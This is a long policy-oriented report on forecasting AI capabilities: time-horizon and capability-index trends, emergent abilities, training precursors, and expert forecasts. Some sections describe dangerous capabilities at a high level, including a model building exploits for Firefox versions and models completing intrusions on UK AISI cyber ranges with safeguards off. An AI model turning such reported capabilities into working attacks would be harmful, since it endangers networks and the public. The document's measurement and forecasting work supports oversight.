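METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task. The original method fits a curve to the results,

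$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t$$

where $p$ is the model's chance of success at a task that takes a person $t$ minutes. The 50% time horizon is the length at which $p$ is one-half, which works out as $2^{\alpha/\beta}$ minutes. For OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, it was 2 hours and 17 minutes. At 80% success it was only 25 minutes, according to figures that tdo (2025) posted in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong.

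Models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can do, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model works for two hours. It also does not mean that the model has an even chance of completing each two-hour task. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

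The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on reporting by The Information, states that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

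The estimates have become less precise as the models have improved. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, from early 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR puts the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is about twelve times the bottom, a gap that models would need more than a year to cover if horizons double every four months. A regulator could not have told from this measurement whether the model had already passed a 40-hour threshold or whether that threshold was more than half a year away.

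The old suite had few very long tasks, and the best models could do most of its tasks. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours on that suite were unreliable. Longer tasks do not seem to have solved the problem. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still say that measurement is becoming harder.

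The human times are uncertain as well. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report that METR had no valid measured time for 29% of its 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. When they compared how long tasks took people with how hard they were for AI models, they found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their result means that a steady doubling time can hide changes in how fast the underlying ability is improving. This matters to a regulator who wants to place a trigger several doublings below the dangerous level.

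A law that tied duties to time horizons would also require someone to measure every relevant model promptly. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, and it does not evaluate every model.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI takes a broader approach and combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses a technique from educational testing that makes it possible to compare students who sat different exams. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, each model has a capability $C_m$ and each benchmark a difficulty $D_b$. With a third number $s_b$ for how sharply scores rise with capability, the expected score is roughly

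$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-s_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

Epoch estimates all of these together from the available results. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the group set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and the scale has no maximum. A highly specialised model can score low despite being very capable in its own field.

The best score rose by about 6 points a year until the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that reasoning models have since raised it by about 14 points a year. A forecast that extended the older trend would have put the best score at 150 points in about June 2027, nearly two years after GPT-5 reached that level.

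Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well eight curves, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date, predict results they were not fitted to. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data, measured its errors over the following months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. In their main comparison, they looked six months ahead. They did this for the ECI, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index of unusual machine-learning problems.

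On the first three measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest (with time horizons on a logarithmic scale). Several accelerating curves did about as well on individual measures, so Epoch could not settle on a precise growth rate. The machine-learning index showed no acceleration, perhaps because models get only five attempts and no outside tools. Using two lines also requires knowing that a break has occurred, and in August 2024 a forecaster had no reasoning models to fit the steeper line to.

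In November 2026 Epoch changed the statistical method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Soon afterwards, Tim H (2026) reported in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the new scores depend on how the calculation treats perfect benchmark scores. Regulators who set a legal threshold at a particular ECI score would have to specify which version of the index applies.

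### Work that a computer can check

Both measures rely heavily on tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as code that can be run against tests. Developers can train models on these tasks by reinforcement learning. Epoch AI cautions that the acceleration it found is concentrated in programming and mathematics and may not extend to work that is harder to verify.

METR's November update included some work of that kind. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores,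 met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the popular trends greatly exaggerate what AI can do on real research tasks. Naam compared time horizons that others had estimated from ECI scores with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the trends predicted.

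This objection is serious when time horizons are used to predict the automation of research or office jobs, but weaker for some of the dangers that worry regulators. An attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked, so hacking resembles the work on which models have improved fastest. METR's suite also includes cybersecurity tasks. Checking advice on growing a pathogen, however, may take weeks in a laboratory. Trends in time horizons are therefore probably better evidence about cyberattacks than about biological weapons.

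### Published extrapolations and what happened

A few extrapolations were specific enough to score. The table below marks a forecast as "late" if the capability arrived before the predicted date, which is the dangerous kind of error for a regulator. AI 2027 is an April 2025 scenario in which AI progress speeds up dramatically as AI takes over AI research. SWE-bench is a benchmark that tests models on fixing real software bugs.

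| Extrapolation | Expected | Observed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-month doubling in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, extended from OpenAI's o3 (110 minutes) | 12-hour horizon in November 2026 | About a working week | Late |
| Cotra's median forecast, January 2026 | 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026 | About a working week by November | Late |
| AI 2027, checked in tdo's thread | 85% on SWE-bench by the end of August 2025 | About 75% during that month | Early |
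| Epoch AI's trend, from data of 1 September 2026 | ECI of 168 on 9 November 2026 | 174 | Late |

The time-horizon comparisons are rough because METR changed its tasks in between, but Cotra's forecast is a useful case because it included a range. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised this to 24 hours because progress might have sped up, and gave a 20% chance of more than 40. Within weeks of the forecast, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, and by November the best models were at about 40.

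When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, the 90% interval around Epoch's trend ran from about 164 to 174. The model scored 174, at the top of the interval, a score the trend line would have reached about five months later. Three months before the release, in mid-August, the trend had looked too fast, because the record was still the 162.5 that Claude Fable 5 had set in June, two points below the line. New records come only when companies release models, so a regulator who checks between releases can easily mistake a pause for a slowdown.

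The AI 2027 scenario predicted faster progress than occurred in 2025, but actual progress may since have overtaken it. METR estimates that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with most of the increase due to AI, though METR would not be surprised if the true overall rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), some of whom wrote the scenario, calculate that if METR's estimate is right, the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the scenario. This speed-up is a different quantity from a SWE-bench score.

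The three late forecasts out of four show that intervals around a trend can be too narrow, because such intervals reflect the scatter of past results and leave out the chance that developers will find a new method. They do not establish that forecasts based on trends are always late. All three missed the same acceleration, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

### A general level and a particular danger

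Trends can still help a regulator decide when to start making a rule. Suppose a regulator in early 2025 had considered a 40-hour time horizon dangerous and needed 18 months to bring a rule fully into effect. With a doubling time of seven months, the formula for setting a trigger early would have set the trigger at about 6.7 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 passed that in February 2026, so the rule would have taken full effect in August 2027, at least nine months after models reached 40 hours. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the trigger would have been 75 minutes. OpenAI's o3 passed that in April 2025, so the rule would have taken full effect in October 2026, at about the right time.

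Nobody knew in early 2025 that 3.6 months would prove the better figure. But the original METR paper had already raised the possibility of faster growth, and a regulator worried mainly about being late could have planned for it. That would have meant starting the process earlier, and perhaps making an unnecessary rule if growth had slowed. METR also notes that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data can lead to very different estimates of where growth will level off.

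A general trend is much less useful for predicting which model will have a particular dangerous ability. In tests that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3, a model with publicly available weights, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that developers had published but users had not yet received. The previous version, GLM-5.2, had an ECI of 152 in June 2026, ten points below the best model at the time, so a regulator tracking only the highest scores would have been watching other companies' models. The regulator also could not have told from an ECI score that the attack would work on Firefox but that Epoch's researchers would fail to reproduce it on Chrome, or whether a better prompt would change that.

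## Capabilities that appear suddenly

A forecaster has no trend to extend when every model so far has failed a task completely. The scores are all zero, and nobody can tell from them whether the next model will fail too. Researchers call it "emergence" when an ability appears at some scale, or at some point in training, after little or no visible sign of it. A regulator who relied on past scores would get no lead time on such an ability, so it matters how common these abilities are and whether anything else gives warning of them.

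### Abilities missing from small models

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, and gives dozens of examples. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, until training compute reached about $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations, and then scores rose sharply. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, models trained with about $10^{22}$ operations did no better than guessing, but models trained with 30 to 50 times as much compute did much better.

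Experts can misread why a model fails. GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the model's basic design might be the cause and proposed trying a different one. Google's PaLM later beat chance with much the same design and about eight times the compute.

Wei and colleagues thought that the compute an ability requires can vary. Better training data, for instance, can produce the ability in a smaller model.

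### The effect of all-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. Suppose a task has $n$ steps, and a model gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others. Its chance of getting all of them right is

$$P(\text{all correct}) = p^n$$

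For a task with 30 steps, this gives:

| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of steps right | Chance of getting all 30 right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 24 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 27 | 4% |
| 0.98 | 29.4 | 55% |

A researcher who counts correct steps would see steady improvement across these three models, while one who counts only perfect answers would see two failures and then a sudden success. A small test makes this worse, because with 100 attempts the first model has an 88% chance of failing all of them and appearing to have no ability.

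Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested whether the sudden jump in GPT-3's arithmetic ability came from the way it was scored. When they counted how many digits were wrong, instead of asking whether the whole answer was right, the jump became a smooth curve. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the small models did slightly better than chance. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, appeared under two scoring methods that give no partial credit. Finally, they created a jump on purpose in a family of image models whose errors shrank smoothly, by counting an image as correct only if its error was below a cutoff.

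The 92% figure would be less impressive if most BIG-Bench tasks used those two scoring methods anyway. Wei and colleagues had also considered whether scoring methods explain the jumps, and thought the explanation incomplete, partly because some jumps occurred on classification tasks, which have no chain of steps to get wrong. An article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI nevertheless suggested that people could stop worrying about unpredictable abilities. The paper is more careful, stating that language models may still have emergent abilities and that only some of the reported ones appear to be mirages.

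### When the harm needs every step

A regulator often needs to know whether a model can complete every step of a task without error. If an attack fails whenever one of its 30 steps goes wrong, the danger depends on the figures in the last column of the table, even if those in the middle column change smoothly. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) make the same point about the dispute in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, writing that in many settings that matter for policy, the outcome of interest may really be all-or-nothing.

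The argument about scoring still helps testers decide what to measure. A regulator who sees that models get 27 of 30 steps right has a warning that someone counting only completed attacks would miss. But the warning is imprecise. If forecasters expect the next model to get each step right between 92% and 98% of the time, its chance of completing all 30 could be from 8% to 55%.

The simple formula can also make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a model gets each step right 80% of the time, can detect when a step has failed, and can try each step up to three times. Its chance of completing each step is then $1 - 0.2^3 = 0.992$, and its chance of completing all 30 is 79%, compared with 0.1% without retries. A model could therefore become dangerous by learning to detect its mistakes, without getting better at the individual steps. Retrying helps more with hacking, where a failed step is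 often obvious and quick to repeat, than with growing a pathogen, where a failed step may ruin weeks of work. An attacker with some expertise could also do the steps that the model is most likely to fail.

### Jumps that survive a change of scoring

Some jumps remain under smoother measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compares the scores of more than 30 models on 12 benchmarks according to each model's loss. The models were trained on the same data and had between 300 million and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). On eight benchmarks, scores improved smoothly as the loss fell. On the other four, models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve.

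Du and colleagues then rescored two of the four benchmarks, both made up of exam questions, using the probability that a model gave to the correct answer. The turning point remained, as it did under the Brier score. The Brier score had improved before that point, but only to 0.75, which a model can get by giving four possible answers equal probability. The early improvement therefore did not reflect any knowledge of the subject.

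This is good evidence that scoring doesn't explain everything, but the four benchmarks cover only two kinds of test, exams and mathematical word problems, each in English and Chinese. Scores also climbed gradually after the turning point, so frequent testing would have shown the first signs of the ability some time before scores were high. The figure of 2.2 applies only to models trained on that data, because losses on different text are not comparable. Researchers found the threshold by training models past it, and a regulator worried about a new ability would not know in advance where its threshold was.

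*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, similarly concludes that some reported jumps disappear under another metric, but that researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures and in models' internal representations during single training runs. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), for example, several continuous measures changed abruptly at the same point in the training of a small model.

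### Two identical models with different abilities

Chance may account for part of the disagreement. A model's parameters start at random values set by a number called the seed. Most studies of emergence train one model of each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models from 200 seeds at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

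Zhao and colleagues found that at many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. As the models got bigger, the share in the successful group rose fairly gradually. A researcher with only one model of each size would still have seen a jump, at whichever size happened to succeed first. The two groups remained under a continuous measure of error, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create them.

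The researchers found a similar split in larger language models. They reset the last layers of two models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, using 80 random seeds for each, and trained them further on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. When these questions made up 10% of the data, the versions of the smaller model split into two groups, while all versions of the larger model performed at about chance or better. This is weaker evidence about dangerous abilities, because the groups differed mainly in whether a model had learnt to answer in the multiple-choice format. Resetting a few layers is also only a rough substitute for training whole models many times, which would take more computing power.

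If the pattern holds for the largest models, testing one of them reveals little about others of the same size. Suppose 30% of training runs at some scale would produce a dangerous ability, and five companies each train one model. Any one company's model would probably lack the ability, but the chance that at least one of the five had it would be 83%. Zhao and colleagues also found that the successful group first appeared at sizes where most models still failed. A forecast of when the typical model will gain a dangerous ability would therefore be too late for the first model to have it.

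### Predicting emergence from weaker models

Snell and colleagues looked for a way to predict an ability while every available model still lacks it. Their method uses fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task. They noticed that fine-tuning makes an ability appear in weaker models, and that more examples make it appear in weaker models still. If $D$ is the number of examples and $E$ is the loss at which the ability appears, the relationship is roughly

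$$E(D) = k(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

Researchers estimate $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$ by fine-tuning weak models on different numbers of examples. They then extrapolate the curve to the few examples that fit in an ordinary prompt, to predict the loss at which a model should have the ability without fine-tuning.

Snell and colleagues fitted the curve to models with 3 billion parameters and checked it on models with 7 and 13 billion. The predictions were close on all four benchmarks. On MMLU, the method could predict emergence using models trained with about a quarter of the compute of the first model to succeed, and it did nearly as well on mathematical word problems. On a test of common sense and one of grammar, it needed models with about half the compute of the first to succeed. If the leading developers quadrupled their training compute every year, the better results would give about a year's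 warning and the worst less than six months.

Snell and colleagues also tried the method on difficult programming problems that all of Meta's LLaMA 2 models failed. They predicted that the family would begin to solve them at about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion). The largest LLaMA 2 model has 70 billion, so nobody could check the prediction. They warn that fine-tuning may be less useful for tasks that require a model to act as an agent and combine many skills, as many of the most worrying tasks do.

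A regulator using this fine-tuning method to forecast a dangerous ability would need worked examples of that ability, and the fine-tuned models would themselves be hazardous. If a model's weights are public, other people can fine-tune it too, so the danger can arrive well before the date forecast for unmodified models.

### Warning signs inside a model

A precursor is a measurable property that appears before an ability does. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) studied a known precursor to the "induction" circuit that many language models develop. This circuit lets a model continue a pattern from earlier in the same text. For example, a model that has read "Ada Lovelace" once can predict "Lovelace" the next time it reads "Ada". Before the circuit forms, another part of the model learns to look back at the previous word or piece of a word.

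Howe trained 30 small models that differed only in their random seeds. The induction ability appeared suddenly in each, between 5,650 and 7,400 steps into training. The order in which the models showed the precursor nearly matched the order in which they gained the ability, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 would be a perfect match). The precursor came a median of 975 steps before the ability, or about 15% of training. A rule based on the model's loss predicted the order equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice, so it mostly detected the ability as it appeared.

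To turn this into a forecast, Howe used 15 of the models to set an interval 300 steps wide and tested it on the other 15, all of which developed the ability within the interval. The same rule, fixed in advance, worked for all 10 runs of a wider model and for 9 of 10 runs in a different artificial language.

Howe also measured false alarms, using models that never gain the ability. Some were trained on data with no repeated passages, so they had no reason to learn induction. Others had only one layer, which is too few for the circuit. The precursor gave no false alarms on these "blocked" runs. Howe then designed a language in which looking at the previous word was useful for another reason. In that language, the simple rule gave a false alarm on all 10 blocked runs. A combined rule, which also required early signs of the behaviour itself, gave no false alarms and warned a median of 1,900 steps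 ahead on the runs that did gain the ability.

These results are impressive for such a small project, but the samples are small. Even if the true false alarm rate were 25%, there would be about a 6% chance of seeing no false alarms in 10 runs. If the danger is rare, a rate that high would make most warnings false, as the earlier calculation showed.

The forecasts also depended on how Howe trained the models. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step, more than doubled the gap between the precursor and the ability. Howe replaced the fixed gap with a ratio, predicting that the ability would appear at about 1.19 times the precursor's step, and this worked on all five runs of a further test. In separate experiments on small models that suddenly learn to generalise long after memorising their training data, the monitor that was best at avoiding false alarms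 stopped giving useful warning when the training method changed, and AI companies change their methods all the time.

Howe is the sole author, the models were tiny, and the work covers one harmless ability whose precursor other researchers had studied for years. Nobody knows of such a precursor for most dangerous abilities. A company also trains its largest model only once, so it has no similar runs for calibrating a rule and no blocked runs for counting false alarms. Howe acknowledges these gaps and suggests that companies build a library of blocked runs.

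Even if the proportional rule worked perfectly, it would give short notice. If an ability appeared 90 days into a training run, the warning would come on about day 76. Two weeks may be enough for a company to pause the run or tighten its security, but no legislature could write a law in that time.

### ARC-AGI-3

Two sets of results from 2026 show how fast the leading models' scores can change. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of unfamiliar games without instructions. A model has to discover the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how efficiently it plays compared with people. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, launched it on 25 March 2026. The launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, reports that people could solve every game at that time and the leading models scored under 1%.

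The record on ARC-AGI-3 was still only 1.5% around the start of June, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. *GPT-6 Astra* (Januschewsky, 2026) gives 7.8% for the OpenAI model before GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in early September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on the adapted one, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

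A forecaster with only the scores of 1.5% and 7.8% could have seen that scores were rising, but would have struggled to say how fast. Adding the same number of percentage points again gives about 14% for the next model. Multiplying the odds of success by the same factor again gives about 32%. Both are far below 62.7%, and two scores are too few to show which method is better.

The setup accounts for much of the rest. The standard setup let GPT-6 Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The adapted setup preserved the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long conversations, which raised its score by 37 points. Shortly before, on 25 August, Bedi (2026) announced in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* that an agent built on GPT-5.6 had won all 183 levels of the public games. Those games are easier than the ones used for the official scores, and Bedi's system let agents learn from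 one another's notes, so the results are not directly comparable. Still, Bedi's result suggests that the older model could do far more than its official score implied, and that testers might have discovered this earlier with better tools.

Other developers' models may jump in the same way. ARC Prize's *Results* lists nine models with ARC-AGI-3 scores dated between 7 October and 17 November. Four scored above 97% and five below 6%. Some of that gap comes from the adapted setups, but even GPT-6 Astra's standard score was more than ten times the highest score among the bottom five. A regulator could not tell from a score of 2% or 5% whether a developer was several years from the top group or one release away.

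### The UK's hardest cyber range

The second case is closer to what worries regulators. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that the models try to break into. The newest, Zero Energy, imitates a well-secured company network with no planted way in. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the results do not show what the public versions would do.

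OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed AISI's test every time. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished and that an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. AISI's blog post on the test adds that no defenders were active and that a setup error had given the models some extra access at the start, so the test was easier than AISI had intended, though GPT-5.6 Sol still failed it.

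A change from never succeeding to always succeeding does not prove that the underlying skill jumped. If a break-in took 30 steps, raising the chance of completing each step from 85% to 99% would raise the chance of finishing from under 1% to 74%. Tests with more gradual scores suggest that the gap between the two models was large, but smaller than a change from never to always implies. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compared the two and found that success rose from 17% to 39% on hard challenges and from 14% to 63% on easy ones. The average on a separate set of longer attack scenarios rose from 27% to 59%.

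AISI also had partial scores from an older, weakly defended range, where a full attack takes 32 steps. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. According to AISI, Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and in April 2026 became the first model to finish, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

These figures provide a check on the simple formula. If each run ended at the first failed step and every step were equally hard, a model that averaged 16 steps would pass each step about 95.3% of the time and finish 22% of its runs. A model that averaged 22 steps would pass each one 97.6% of the time and finish 46% of its runs. Both models finished less often than these assumptions predict, perhaps because some steps are much harder than others, though ten runs are too few to be sure. The average number of steps can therefore show that models are getting close to a complete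 attack, but it may be a poor guide to how often they will succeed.

These scores gave some warning. By April, anyone following them could see that models were beginning to carry out whole attacks on weak networks, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that a second company's model had done the same. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about five months after the first success. Before the release, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model belonged in its highest category of cyber risk. A regulator with measures ready could have acted on either signal, but five months is less than half the time that the hypothetical regulator described at the start needed to decide, legislate and wait for companies to comply.

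People also couldn't tell from the partial scores when a model would defeat a well-secured network. AISI's staff, who had built both ranges and seen every score, had expected Zero Energy to last "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026). Irregular's hardest category, Elite, is now in the position that Zero Energy was in before GPT-6 Astra. Neither of the models Irregular compared solved any Elite challenges, and nobody can tell from those zero scores how close the next model will be to solving one.

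## How well experts and AI forecasters have predicted AI progress

Other people, like AISI's staff, have been surprised by how fast AI improved. Many have put dates and probabilities on its progress, and enough of those dates have passed to score their forecasts. Most human forecasters expected test scores to rise more slowly than they did, although in principle they can do better than a trend line by taking account of company plans, new methods and the chance that a trend will break. Their record on what AI does outside tests is more mixed, and includes one large overestimate of how much AI would help novices in a laboratory.

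### Tournaments from 2019 to 2022

In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. The forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of relevant publications. AI seems to have been harder to predict than most subjects. The forecasters' average log score, a measure of accuracy on which higher is better, was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the platform.

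In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for four benchmarks from another platform, Hypermind. The largest error was on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The best model scored about 7% at the time, and the forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022, but the actual score was 50%. They also underestimated progress on the MMLU exams, expecting 57% when the best model reached 68%. But they overestimated progress on a test of whether image classifiers can withstand images deliberately altered to fool them.

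The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022. Its 169 participants included experts on AI and other threats, and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about geopolitics. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* scores their forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known by 2025. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across that question and three benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

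Both groups overestimated progress in some other technologies, such as capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not cautious about everything. The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend, partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

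A regulator probably can't use such questions to decide whose warnings of disaster to trust, because the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on near-term questions and beliefs about long-term risks. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts were more worried than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

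A forecast with low odds can still be useful to a regulator who acts on small probabilities. If an Olympiad gold medal had been a dangerous capability, and the cost-loss ratio had been 2% as in the earlier example, even the superforecasters' 2.3% would have justified acting. A regulator who waited for the median forecast date would have acted too late.

### The biological-risk study

The closest test of a forecast as a policy trigger concerns biology. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The researchers then asked how those estimates would change if AI models reached specified levels of ability. One was matching a top team of virologists on the Virology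 Capabilities Test, a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if a model matched the virologists. Regulators need forecasts in this form, with a test, a score and a change in risk. If a regulator had decided to act whenever the risk exceeded 1% a year, it would have acted once a model matched the virologists on the test.

Most participants expected this to happen after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 did it in April 2025, within months of the survey. A regulator who relied on the median date and needed 18 months to bring in new duties would have planned to start work around the middle of 2029.

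The participants got the date badly wrong, and people also failed to notice the capability when it arrived. They already knew that o3 did well on the test. *AI and biological risk* reports that it beat 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own areas. But the forecast compared AI with a team, so researchers needed scores from teams of virologists to tell whether a model had crossed the threshold. Williams and colleagues ran that comparison because the experts' answers had shown that the result would matter, and published it in July. If a regulator had collected the human scores beforehand and tested each new model, it could have known that o3 had crossed the threshold as soon as the model was available, though it would still have had no advance warning.

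It is less clear that the risk really rose fivefold. To be consistent, someone who puts the risk at 0.3% overall, and at 1.5% if a model passes the test, must think a pass is at most 20% likely and should raise their estimate to 1.5% on learning that a model has passed. But when the institute asked another group almost the same question about 2028 later in 2025, after the result was public, the median was still 0.3%. The comparison is rough because the participants were different and the later question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Still, it suggests that experts may find a test result less alarming once it has happened than when it was hypothetical.

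The study's findings on safeguards are more encouraging. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%. This fell to 0.4% if companies stopped users from bypassing their models' safeguards and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the measures would remove about two-thirds of the total risk and almost 90% of the risk AI had added.

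### A laboratory trial that AI barely affected

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the later survey, which was mainly about an experiment. Active Site, a non-profit, gave 153 novices eight weeks, laboratory materials and minimal instructions to do tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The main tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus by putting DNA into cells. A random half of the novices could use the internet. The other half could use the internet and several language models from the summer of 2025, some with their biological safeguards removed.

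Before the results were known, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted how many novices in each group would complete all three tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The percentages correspond to about five people in the first group and four in the second. These numbers are too small to rule out a modest benefit from AI. If the true success rate with AI were 10%, a group of 77 people would have four or fewer successes about one time in nine. If the rate were 27%, the chance of so few successes would be about one in a million, so the median forecast was clearly too high. The virologists knew the most about the work but made the least accurate forecasts, although the differences between groups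 are uncertain because there were only 17 virologists.

AI helps novices much more with biology tasks on a computer than with work at a laboratory bench. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that with AI, people with limited training could perform at or above expert level on computer-based tasks. Someone who saw only that result, or o3's score on the virology test, could easily overestimate what a novice with AI could do in a laboratory.

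The experts' conditional forecasts do not seem to allow enough for this difference. In the first study, success on a written test raised the forecast yearly risk from 0.3% to 1.5%. In the second, Parry and colleagues asked participants to imagine that a repeat of the trial found 25% of novices succeeding with AI and 5% without it, and the median forecast rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold gain in practical success is surely more worrying than success on a written test. The gap may be partly due to the studies having different participants, but a regulator should be wary of treating 1.5% as a measurement.

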